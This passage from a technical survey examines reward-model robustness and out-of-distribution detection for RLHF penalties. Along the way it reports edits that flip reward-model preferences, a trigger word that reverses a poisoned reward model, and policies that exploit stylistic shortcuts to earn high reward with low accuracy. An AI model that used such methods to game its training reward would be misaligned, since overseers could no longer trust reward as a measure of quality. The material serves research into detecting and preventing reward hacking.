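Small changes in wording had large effects too. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. Scores also correlated with how closely a response resembled the style of a particular language model. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each reward model some reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

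### Edits that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for the edits that do the most damage. A reward model counts as unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks the original pair correctly but an edited version wrongly, even though people would still prefer the same response. In one procedure, GPT-4o rewrites the words the score is most sensitive to until the ranking flips. Another adds a warning that the better response may be harmful or misleading and a note that the worse one is helpful and safe. A third inserts a trigger word into the prompt, which reverses the preferences of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

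The study then looks for the internal features behind these reversals. For feature $j$, let $d_j$ be the absolute difference between its values on the two responses, and let $\tilde d_j$ be the same difference after the edit. The feature is unstable if

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,d_j - \tilde d_j\,]\,\big| > \tau$$

where the average runs over many pairs and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold.

The researchers compared the reward model's hidden state at layer 12, averaged over the response, with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a much longer vector in which only a few entries are active. They trained a small classifier on labelled examples to distinguish edited pairs from originals. For a Skywork 8B model on harmlessness data, the classifier detected paraphrased pairs with 50.9% accuracy from the averaged hidden state, barely better than guessing,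 and 94.6% from the sparse features. It detected pairs with added warnings with 68.9% and 93.9% accuracy, respectively.

The sparse features are computed from the hidden states, so the hidden states did contain traces of the edits, but in a form that the classifier could hardly use directly. An ordinary distance in the raw features might also miss them. The classifier was trained on examples of each kind of edit, so its results don't establish that a distance in the sparse features would catch a new exploit.

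The study also tried two corrections that leave the reward model's weights alone. Steering suppresses the sparse features that the edits activate most. Residual correction adds a learned term to the score, trained to restore the ranking of edited pairs and to stay near zero on the originals. For the same reward model:

| Edit and correction | Edited pairs ranked correctly | Original pairs ranked correctly |
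|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, no correction | 0% | 100% |
| Paraphrase, steering | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| Paraphrase, residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Added warnings, residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% |

Paraphrases were thus easy to detect but hard to correct. The starting figures are 0% and 100% because the researchers kept only edits that reversed a correct ranking. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can do harm, but not how often ordinary rewording does. One could also argue that a warning that a response may be misleading changes the response's quality.

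### Unfamiliar prompts, responses and topics

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that separated the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. To test a DeBERTa reward model, the team machine-translated English texts, their summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its actual accuracy.

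| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also varied the degree of novelty by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. As they corrupted more of a response, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was most overconfident on moderately unfamiliar responses. With heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on ordinary English. This is a problem for a penalty that grows with distance, because it would penalize moderately unfamiliar responses, where overconfidence was worst, less than heavily corrupted ones.

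Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. But a reward model that barely uses the prompt can't detect an answer to the wrong question. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found this failure in a Qwen process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When they attached solutions to unrelated questions, its rewards hardly changed, while a Skywork model's typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

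Rewording a prompt can also change how a reward model ranks responses. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave 24 reward models three versions of each prompt with the same four responses. The model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the responses the same way all three times in only 58% of cases. The test is strict, since four responses have 24 possible orders, but the three versions asked for the same thing.

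The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a process reward model trained on mathematics that carried over to physics and chemistry but did significantly worse in psychology and history. *RM-OPD* (2026) took reward models that write out their judgements, trained them in three specialist domains, and then tested them. On unfamiliar chat tasks, one training method raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.0% and another lowered it to 58.1%. On one creative writing test, however, the second method scored 67.7% and the first 65.0%. We can therefore predict little about the size of the error from a topic's novelty unless we also know how the reward model was trained.

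### Novelty that a policy produces

A policy develops its own unfamiliar style during training, and a reward model that passes handmade tests may still be vulnerable to it. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions or changed their verbosity, the rewards from both process reward models moved by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so style seemed harmless by that test. But when they trained policies against such models on competition mathematics, rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

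*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for a reward from a language model judge. The policy's answers changed and grew longer over 100 training steps, but the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. In this run novelty did not lead to overrating, so penalizing it could only have held the policy back. The tasks had an answer key and the run was short, so the result may not extend to open-ended writing or longer optimization.

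### Which changes are nuisances for which reward models?

To sort these results, we can set a tolerance, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for harmful shifts. Suppose a change counts as a nuisance for a reward model if it costs at most 5 points of ranking accuracy. For style we can require that Easy and Hard accuracy differ by at most 5 points. The published figures then give the following counts, with only the seven models that output a score directly included for Wu and colleagues:

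| Change | Source | Reward models for which it is a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Added quotation marks | Wu and colleagues | 7 of 7 |
| Keyboard typos | Wu and colleagues | 3 of 7 |
| Swapped answer formats | Wu and colleagues | 2 of 7 |
| African American Language | Mire and colleagues | 13 of 17 |
| Length and Markdown | Liu and colleagues; *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 1 of 28 |
| Translated prompts | LeVine and colleagues | 1 of 1 |
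| Translated responses | LeVine and colleagues | 0 of 1 |

The 5-point limit is arbitrary, and most rows don't measure shifts that both responses share. A different limit would change the counts, but the harmless changes would still differ between reward models.

Tuning the penalty strength $\gamma$ for each reward model would not resolve this. URM 8B lost almost nothing on typos and 8 points on swapped answer formats, while InternLM2 20B lost 7 points on typos and nothing on swapped formats. With the same reference set, a general-purpose encoder gives the same distances for every reward model. If it places typos farther out than swapped formats, the order is right for InternLM2 and wrong for URM, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Using each reward model's own preference data as the reference set could change the distances, but they would reflect what the data contained, not what the model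 learned from it.

### Making the reward model more robust

One reply is that these are faults of the reward model, and that developers should repair it instead of penalising the policy. Wu and colleagues tried this by pairing each training response $y$ with a paraphrase $\tilde y$ and minimising the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the score in the training data and $\alpha$, which they set to 10, controls how strongly training pulls the two rewards together. On RewardBench's difficult chat problems, the average accuracy loss from the changes in their benchmark fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. The improvement extended to changes not used in training. When they used the reward models to improve a policy's responses, a language model judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

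Training a model specifically for rewards may also make it less sensitive to rewording, even without a special loss term. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compared models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. Under one kind of rewording, some general-purpose models changed their verdict between success and failure on more than half of the recordings, while dedicated reward models were much more consistent.

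If such training succeeds, more of the novelty that a general-purpose encoder detects will be harmless, and the case against penalising it will be stronger. So far it has succeeded only partly. On the difficult chat problems, the robust model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original pairs and rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the altered pairs, so more than half of the narrowing between the two came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Removing one cue at a time has also had mixed results. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports better accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks, but worse accuracy where it had less of the paragraph cue.

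A reward model can also be too robust to style, since style matters when the prompt asks for it. Zhou and Li wrote prompts that each call for one of four responses, which differ in style. For the term "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. A model trained to give all four styles the same score could only guess, and would be right 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models chose the right response 49% of the time.

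## What do general-purpose encoders detect, and what is lost when they are fine-tuned?

Preference training adapts a general-purpose language model's features to one task. We can study its effect on outlier detection by comparing a network's features before and after fine-tuning. Researchers have done this mostly with classifiers, which sort texts into fixed classes. Pretrained features were usually better at detecting text from an unfamiliar source, and fine-tuned features were better at detecting unfamiliar classes.

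### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

The closest direct comparison dates from 2023. Chen and colleagues, whose film reviews served as an example in the first section, used a RoBERTa model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They took one vector per text from its last layer. Because the texts belong to classes, their outlier score was the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$, not to a single overall mean:

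$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

In four pairs of datasets, the familiar texts and the outliers had the same classes but came from different sources. Chen and colleagues call this non-semantic shift. In four other pairs, which had semantic shift, the outliers were news items or requests to a dialogue system from classes absent from training. The averages, in percent, were:

| Features | Non-semantic shift: AUROC | FAR95 | Semantic shift: AUROC | FAR95 |
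|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 93.3 | 29.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 33.9 |

The reversal also appears when novelty is measured by distance to the nearest neighbours in the training set instead of Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning, FAR95 rose from 28.7% to 81.0% on non-semantic shift and fell from 63.9% to 32.8% on semantic shift.

The averages hide large differences between datasets, however. These are the FAR95 figures for Mahalanobis distance:

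| Familiar texts | Outliers | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.0 | 91.3 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 1.5 | 47.8 |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4 | 88.5 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 |
| News Category articles | Unseen categories | 90.1 | 58.2 |
| AG News articles | Unseen categories | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| ROSTD requests | Unseen kinds of request | 31.3 | 1.1 |
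| CLINC requests | Unseen kinds of request | 73.3 | 12.3 |

Pretrained features separated the film reviews almost perfectly, but they accepted 59% of outliers on average when the texts were tweets and Wikipedia comments. Fine-tuned features detected nearly all new kinds of request in ROSTD, yet they accepted more than half of the articles from unseen news categories. Fine-tuning changed the results in the expected direction for every pair, but neither set of features was consistently reliable for any type of shift.

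Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) report more favorable results for pretrained features in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* They also used RoBERTa, with posts from 20 internet newsgroups as the familiar texts and seven other datasets as outliers, including film reviews, image captions and requests to a dialogue system. With pretrained features, FAR95 was 0% for six of the outlier datasets and 1.2% for the seventh. After ordinary fine-tuning on the newsgroup posts, it ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%. These outliers are easy to detect because they differ from the familiar texts in topic, purpose and source.

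When the outliers were unseen categories from the same news site, the Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained features detected them little better than guessing. Its AUROC was 55.0% and its FAR95 was 93.9%, compared with 87.7% and 46.7% after fine-tuning. The distance to the nearest neighbour in the same pretrained features gave an AUROC of 81.6%, so the features held useful information about the new categories that the Mahalanobis distance missed.

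### What fades during training

The short and long film reviews are easy to tell apart by length, but length is little help in predicting whether a reviewer liked the film. Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes such properties from the features. They tested this at successive stages of fine-tuning on the short reviews by training probes, small classifiers that try to recover a property from a network's features. One probe was trained to predict sentence length, and another to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

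As the network became better at recognising praise, both probes became less accurate and the network became worse at detecting the long reviews. This supports the explanation, though a property may still be present when a probe fails, in a form that the probe can't detect, as traces of edited responses were in a reward model's averaged hidden states.

Uppaal and colleagues describe the same change geometrically. In pretrained features, the newsgroup posts formed one tight cluster. The mean vectors of different newsgroups were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from its own group's mean. After one pass through the training data, the means were 91 degrees apart and a typical post lay 19.6 degrees from its group's mean, so the single cluster had split into 20. Texts from other sources lay outside the single cluster before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned network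 tended to place them between the clusters of the newsgroups they most resembled.

Fine-tuning helped when the unseen categories came from the same news site as the known ones. Articles from both had shared a cluster before fine-tuning, and learning to separate the known categories also moved the unseen ones away from them.

Much of the harm can come after the classifier has stopped improving. In one experiment, Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on long film reviews and used short ones as outliers:

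| Passes through the training data | Accuracy on familiar reviews | AUROC | FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 50.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 47.8 |
| 10 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 61.8 |

The last nine passes raised accuracy by 0.1 points and more than doubled the share of outliers that the detector accepted. Stopping early would have avoided most of this harm, but even one pass raised FAR95 from 0.4% to 25.4%.

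### Keeping the old features

If the loss of general features causes the missed outliers, then preserving those features should reduce the misses. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this. RecAdam is an optimiser that discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values. A higher learning rate for the classifier's last layer lets that layer do more of the adapting. Finally, one can train the last layer alone before training the whole network. They also tested a margin loss, an extra training objective that draws texts of one class together and pushes different classes apart. FAR95 was as follows:

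| Training | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained features) | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| With RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Higher learning rate for the last layer | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| With margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 |

All four methods reduced the misses on non-semantic shift, as the explanation predicts, but none performed nearly as well as the pretrained features. The two that helped most also detected semantic shift somewhat less well.

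Freezing the pretrained network preserves its features but makes the classifier less accurate. When Uppaal and colleagues trained only the last layer on the newsgroup posts, accuracy reached 61% after 100 passes through the data. Training the whole network reached 86% after 10 passes.

An ensemble of fine-tuned models does not restore what fine-tuning removes either. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers from different random seeds and summed their distances, which lowered FAR95 on non-semantic shift only from 81.0% to 80.6%. All five had trained on the same labels, so they had presumably lost much the same features. Using the original pretrained network alongside the fine-tuned one worked much better, and Chen and colleagues based a combined score called GNOME on this idea.

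### Encoders differ from one another

"Pretrained features" can mean several things even within one network, because a language model computes a vector for every token at every layer and the user must pool these into one vector per text. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of pooling with the pretrained RoBERTa:

| Pooling | FAR95, non-semantic shift | FAR95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token, last layer | 29.9 | 70.7 |
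| Average over tokens, last layer | 36.1 | 56.4 |
| Average over tokens, first and last layers | 36.0 | 47.5 |

Averaging lowered detection by about 6 points on non-semantic shift and raised it by 14 to 23 points on semantic shift. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between the opening token and the average over tokens, but they compared them on the newsgroup task, where detection was already near perfect.

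The choice of network mattered even more. On non-semantic shift, the pretrained features of BERT, an older encoder, had a FAR95 of 60.6%. Those of a RoBERTa three times as large had a FAR95 of 58.7%, about twice the smaller RoBERTa's rate. After fine-tuning, all three networks had similar rates, 81% to 85% on non-semantic shift and 33% to 35% on semantic shift. We can therefore infer less about one general-purpose encoder from another's results than we might expect.

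### Repeats on larger models

Current reward models have billions of parameters and usually start from models trained to predict the next token. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested models of this kind, the LLaMA series from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They measured outlier detection with frozen models and again after fine-tuning the smallest one. FAR95 for Mahalanobis distance was:

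| Familiar texts and outliers | 7B, frozen | 65B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, texts from other tasks | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Newsgroup posts, texts from other tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Banking requests, unseen kinds | 56.8 | 25.5 | 23.1 |
| Travel requests, unseen kinds | 68.0 | 18.2 | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning seems to have avoided the trade-off here, since it improved the detection of unseen requests and did almost no harm elsewhere. The fine-tuned model still worked as a language model. It learned to generate the class name as its next tokens, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. When Liu and colleagues replaced the output layer with a classifier, every detector did worse than after the generative training, especially those based on distance. A reward model is more like the classifier version, because it replaces the language model's output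 layer with one that returns a score.

The choice of outliers is another limitation. Liu and colleagues didn't test long film reviews against short ones, because both belong to the same task. Fine-tuning had damaged RoBERTa most in that case.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested newer models, but only frozen, so it repeats only half of the comparison between frozen and fine-tuned encoders. It measured distances using a single mean for all familiar texts, as a reward penalty would. The AUROC for detecting requests outside the known kinds in CLINC rose from 79.1% with BERT to 85.6% with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90.3% with the 4-billion-parameter one. For telling short film reviews from texts in other collections, the AUROC was 96.5% with BERT, 93.9% with the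 smaller Qwen3 and 95.1% with the larger, so the larger models did no better than BERT on that task.

The choice of distance measure also mattered less in the largest model. Besides Mahalanobis distance, Barkley and colleagues tested a score that a small additional network computes from the local shape of the reference distribution. On the film reviews, this score's AUROC was 17.5 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance in the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.2 points lower in the largest.

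These results suggest that larger frozen models are getting better at detecting unfamiliar content within a familiar domain, which was pretrained RoBERTa's main weakness. They do not show how much of the old trade-off remains in a large model with a scalar output.

### How many features can hide one

Because a broad encoder represents so many properties, unrelated features can dilute the signal from an exploit. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 style features nearly hid the invented citations. We can calculate how this dilution depends on the number of features.

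Suppose, as in that example, that the encoder's $d$ features are independent and normally distributed over the reference set, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance $D^2$ is then a sum of $d$ squares, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so it has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. Now take responses that are ordinary in every respect except that one feature is shifted by $\delta$ standard deviations. Their average $D^2$ is higher by $\delta^2$. Measured in standard deviations of the reference score, the rise is

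$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

A shift of 6 standard deviations is enormous for a single feature, and it adds 36 to the squared distance however many other features there are. How far those 36 points stand out depends on $d$:

| Number of features | Mean of $D^2$ | Standard deviation of $D^2$ | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 2.5 |
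| 1,000 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 0.8 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.4 |

With one feature, the detector would be almost perfect. With 1,000, its AUROC would be about 71% and its FAR95 about 80%. Catching half of the shifted responses while accepting 95% of the reference set would require a shift of 8.6 standard deviations with 1,000 features, or 12.2 with 4,096.

Small shifts across every feature, by contrast, can add up to a large increase in the score. If a new style moves each of 1,000 features by half a standard deviation, no single feature looks unusual, but the squared distance rises by $1{,}000 \times 0.25 = 250$. That is 5.6 standard deviations of the reference score, about seven times the rise from the single large shift. The same encoder can therefore flag a harmless change of style and miss a harmful change in one property.

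The penalty has the same imbalance. With 1,000 features and $\gamma = 0.5$, the distance of an ordinary response is about 31.6. The shift of 6 in one feature raises the distance to about 32.2, which increases the penalty by 0.3 points of reward. The new style raises it to about 35.4, which increases the penalty by 1.9 points. If the exploit adds 2 points of reward, the net gain is still about 1.7 points.

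### How far the calculation applies to real features

The assumption of independence is less restrictive than it looks, because Mahalanobis distance removes correlations. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write the squared distance as

$$D^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $l_j$ is the deviation along the $j$-th principal direction of the reference set and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. The calculation above applies to these directions, even when the original features are correlated.

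Normality is a stronger assumption, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that image features often violate it. If features take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, the reference score varies more and a shift of 6 is even harder to detect.

However, the shift may be larger than 6 standard deviations. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ gives the most weight to the directions that vary least, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) emphasises. If hardly any reference responses contain invented citations and the encoder has a direction for that property, a response with one invented citation could be 30 standard deviations from the mean along that direction. Its squared distance would rise by 900, which is 20 standard deviations of the reference score with 1,000 features, and the detector would easily flag it. Dilution is a danger mainly for properties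 that vary in the reference set, or that the encoder spreads over directions that vary for other reasons.

Ren and colleagues observed dilution in an image classifier trained on 100 classes. Pictures from new classes differed clearly from familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed so much to the total that the AUROC was only 75.0%. They also simulated outliers that differed in a single feature, and the AUROC was 83.1%, even though that feature alone was enough to identify the outliers.

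Replacing Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the nearest neighbours does not remove the difficulty. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a bound on how well that distance can separate familiar inputs from outliers. The error term in the bound grows with

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m}$$

where $N$ is the number of reference points, $k$ says which neighbour the method uses and $m$ is the number of features. For the tenth neighbour among 50,000 points, this quantity is 0.43 with 10 features and 0.996 with 2,048. Too few features also do harm, because they may omit whatever distinguishes the outliers.

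### Removing the shared variation

The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose is to subtract a background distance. For each class $c$ they compute

$$D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z)$$

and take the smallest value. Here $D_c$ is the distance to the class mean, using the variation within classes, and $D_0$ is the distance to the overall mean, using the variation in the whole training set. In directions that have nothing to do with the classes, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. The AUROC in the simulation rose from 83.1% to 100%.

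On the CLINC requests, pretrained BERT features had an AUROC of 75.5% with the ordinary distance and 92.0% after the subtraction. Fine-tuned features had an AUROC of 97.9% with the ordinary distance, and the subtraction did not improve it. The subtraction therefore provided about three quarters of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning without any training. The pretrained network already represented much of what distinguished the new requests, but irrelevant variation had obscured it.

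A reward model has no classes, so it can't use the subtraction as it stands. With one mean for the whole reference set, $D_c$ and $D_0$ are the same distance and their difference is always zero. The user would need a second, broader collection of texts to define the background, and would have to decide which variation in it counts as irrelevant.

Two language models can also provide the comparison. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability that a pretrained model gives a text by the probability from the same model after fine-tuning on familiar texts. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and short film reviews as outliers, the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 100%. A single model's probability had an AUROC of 0.8%, so it almost always ranked the reviews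 as more familiar than the posts. The likely reason is length, since a text with fewer words is more probable. Dividing the two probabilities cancels most of that effect.

Another approach is to discard irrelevant features. Ghosal and colleagues trained an image classifier to use only the features most relevant to each class. With nearest-neighbour distances, this reduced the share of outliers accepted from 47.2% to 31.3%. However, they judged relevance by usefulness to the classifier. The same rule in a reward model would keep the features that raise or lower its score. It could discard citation accuracy, which in the earlier worked example affected quality but not the head's score.

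### What carries over to reward models

These experiments measured whether a detector could recognise outliers, not whether the classifier mislabelled them. The difference matters most for non-semantic shift, where the correct label is still one the classifier was trained to predict. If a classifier trained on short reviews also labels long ones correctly, the long reviews don't need to be flagged. In that case the fine-tuned features' failure to separate them is appropriate, and the pretrained features' near-perfect detection produces false alarms.

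Chen and colleagues defend rejecting such texts because accuracy tends to drop significantly under non-semantic shift, and mistakes can have serious consequences. The evidence from Arora, Huang and He is more mixed. Flagging these texts with an encoder would have been useless for their sentiment classifier but valuable for their classifier of sentence pairs. Rejecting a text in those settings also does less harm than penalising it during policy training, because a rejected text can be passed to a person, while a penalised policy learns to stop writing such texts.

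The dilution calculation depends only on the distance and the number of features, so it also applies to a reward model's own features, which may number several thousand.

The effect of fine-tuning is harder to generalize to reward models. The clusters that Uppaal and colleagues describe come from learning separate classes, but a reward model learns a single scale. Developers often train reward models for only one pass through the comparisons, and in the film-review experiment, one pass did much less harm than ten. Preference data also cover many topics and kinds of request, whereas RoBERTa learned only from praise and criticism of films.

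The labels also determine which properties fine-tuning preserves. Length did little to help predict sentiment labels, so the network's representation of it weakened. Preference labels often favor longer responses, so a reward model may well keep information about length and lose other properties instead. Whether it keeps information about citation accuracy depends on whether that accuracy helped predict the annotators' choices.

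## What does a distance in reward-model features measure?

Under certain assumptions, a distance in reward-model features limits how wrong the reward can be. A distance in a general-purpose encoder's features lacks this justification, though the encoder may keep properties that preference training would weaken. Zhang and colleagues derive the limit and base a training method on it, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). In their derivation, the distance is large when the preference data contain little evidence about the reward head's weights in the direction of a response's features.

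### From the head's weights to the reward error

Zhang and colleagues reason that a language model learns its features from a vast amount of text, whereas the head's weights depend strictly on the preference data. They therefore look for the error in the weights. Let $\hat\phi$ be the learned weights and $\phi^*$ the ideal ones. The first assumption is that true quality is nearly linear in the features:

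$$q(x,y) = \phi^{*\top} e(x,y) + c(x,y), \qquad |c(x,y)| \le c_0$$

The reward is $r = \hat\phi^\top e$, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$|r - q| \le \big|(\hat\phi - \phi^*)^\top e\big| + c_0$$

What matters is therefore how far the learned weights are from the ideal ones in the direction of $e$. This depends on the training responses, which Zhang and colleagues summarise in a matrix:

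$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ e(x_i,y_c)\,e(x_i,y_c)^\top + e(x_i,y_r)\,e(x_i,y_r)^\top \Big]$$

Each outer product $ee^\top$ is a $d \times d$ table of the products of every pair of features, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that ensures $M$ has an inverse. $M$ is large in directions where many training responses have large values. Zhang and colleagues argue that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

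$$\sqrt{(\hat\phi-\phi^*)^\top M (\hat\phi-\phi^*)} \le b$$

where $b$ depends on the data and grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The weights can be only slightly wrong in directions where $M$ is large, and very wrong where it is small.

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which for any such matrix gives $|u^\top v| \le \sqrt{u^\top M u}\,\sqrt{v^\top M^{-1} v}$. Setting $u = \hat\phi - \phi^*$ and $v = e$ yields

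$$|r - q| \le b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e} + c_0$$

The constant $c_0$ is the same for every response, so Zhang and colleagues drop it and use the first term as the uncertainty of the reward.

### What the bound assumes

Zhang and colleagues obtain near-linearity by assuming an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how training on one example changes the output on another. In this idealised setting the features hardly change during training, so we can treat them as fixed. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume fixed features and a linear reward in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and note that developers may train the features too. The constant $c_0$ has to cover everything that a linear head can't express, including any property missing from the features.

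Considering only errors in the head also understates the uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) calculates how far a reward model's parameters must move before a response's score crosses the average for its prompt. To a first approximation, the required change is no larger when the whole network can move than when only the head can. The head-only calculation was still informative, because responses that withstood larger changes to the head also tended to withstand random changes to the whole network, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

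### A common direction and a rare one

Suppose there are two features and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1000 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

This would happen if 1,000 training responses had a value of 1 or −1 on the first feature, only 10 of them did on the second, and the two features were uncorrelated. A unit step would then have a distance of $\sqrt{1/1000} \approx 0.03$ along the first feature and $\sqrt{1/10} \approx 0.32$ along the second. If $b^2 = 10$, the penalties for these steps are 0.1 and 1.0 points of reward.

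The rare direction also contributes most of the distance when a response combines the two. A response at $(3, 1)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 0.33$, so three steps in the common direction add almost nothing to the distance from one step in the rare direction. Developers would need 990 more training responses that use the second feature to make a step in the rare direction add as little distance as a step in the common one.

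The bound limits how large the error can be, but the actual error may be smaller. The head's second weight might be exactly right despite the lack of data, and flagging a response for its large value on that feature would then be a false alarm.

### Features that the head ignores

The learned weights $\hat\phi$ do not appear in the distance. Suppose they are $(2, 0)$, so that the head ignores the second feature:

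| Features | Reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.03 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.32 |

The first and third responses get the same reward, but the third is ten times as uncertain because the second weight of zero is also an estimate. With $b^2 = 10$ and only 10 responses to learn from, the ideal second weight could lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

The reward model's features can therefore include properties that don't affect its score. The earlier example of three responses simplified this by letting the amount of detail, $u$, stand for all of the features. A real last-layer embedding has thousands of features, and the distance uses them all, while the head computes only one weighted sum of them. If the embedding still represents the accuracy of citations, the distance can flag the literature review with invented citations even though the head gives that property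 no weight. But if the embedding still represents style, the distance will also flag the harmless rhyming couplets.

We could try to remove such false alarms by measuring distance only along the head's weights. But the projection of a response onto those weights is its reward, apart from a scale factor. The Mahalanobis distance would become

$$\frac{|r - \bar r|}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the reference set. This only measures how unusual the score is. An excellent answer and an exploit with the same reward would receive the same penalty.

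Scaling each feature by its weight is a milder option. Without $\lambda$, this doesn't change the distance as long as no weight is zero, because the inverse matrix undoes the scaling. With $\lambda$, it does. In the example above with $\lambda = 1$, a step along the rare feature has a distance of $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$. If training shrinks that feature to a hundredth of its size, the step becomes 0.01, the matrix entry becomes 1.001, and the distance falls to about 0.01. A property can therefore remain in the embedding but contribute almost nothing to the distance.

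### How it differs from Mahalanobis distance

For $n$ training responses with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$M = n\,(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top) + \lambda I$$

The factor $n$ makes the distance shrink as data accumulate. Quadrupling the number of responses of the same kind halves it, apart from the effect of $\lambda$, but leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. A response can therefore be unusual and still have a reliable reward if the preference data contain many examples even in rare directions.

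The term $\mu\mu^\top$ appears because $M$ is computed without subtracting the mean from the features. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 over 1,000 responses, which gives $M = 101{,}000$. A response at the mean has a distance of 0.03. A response at zero has a distance of 0, although it lies ten standard deviations from the mean. Its uncertainty is zero because every linear head without a constant term gives it a reward of zero. But Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so this apparent certainty is not meaningful.

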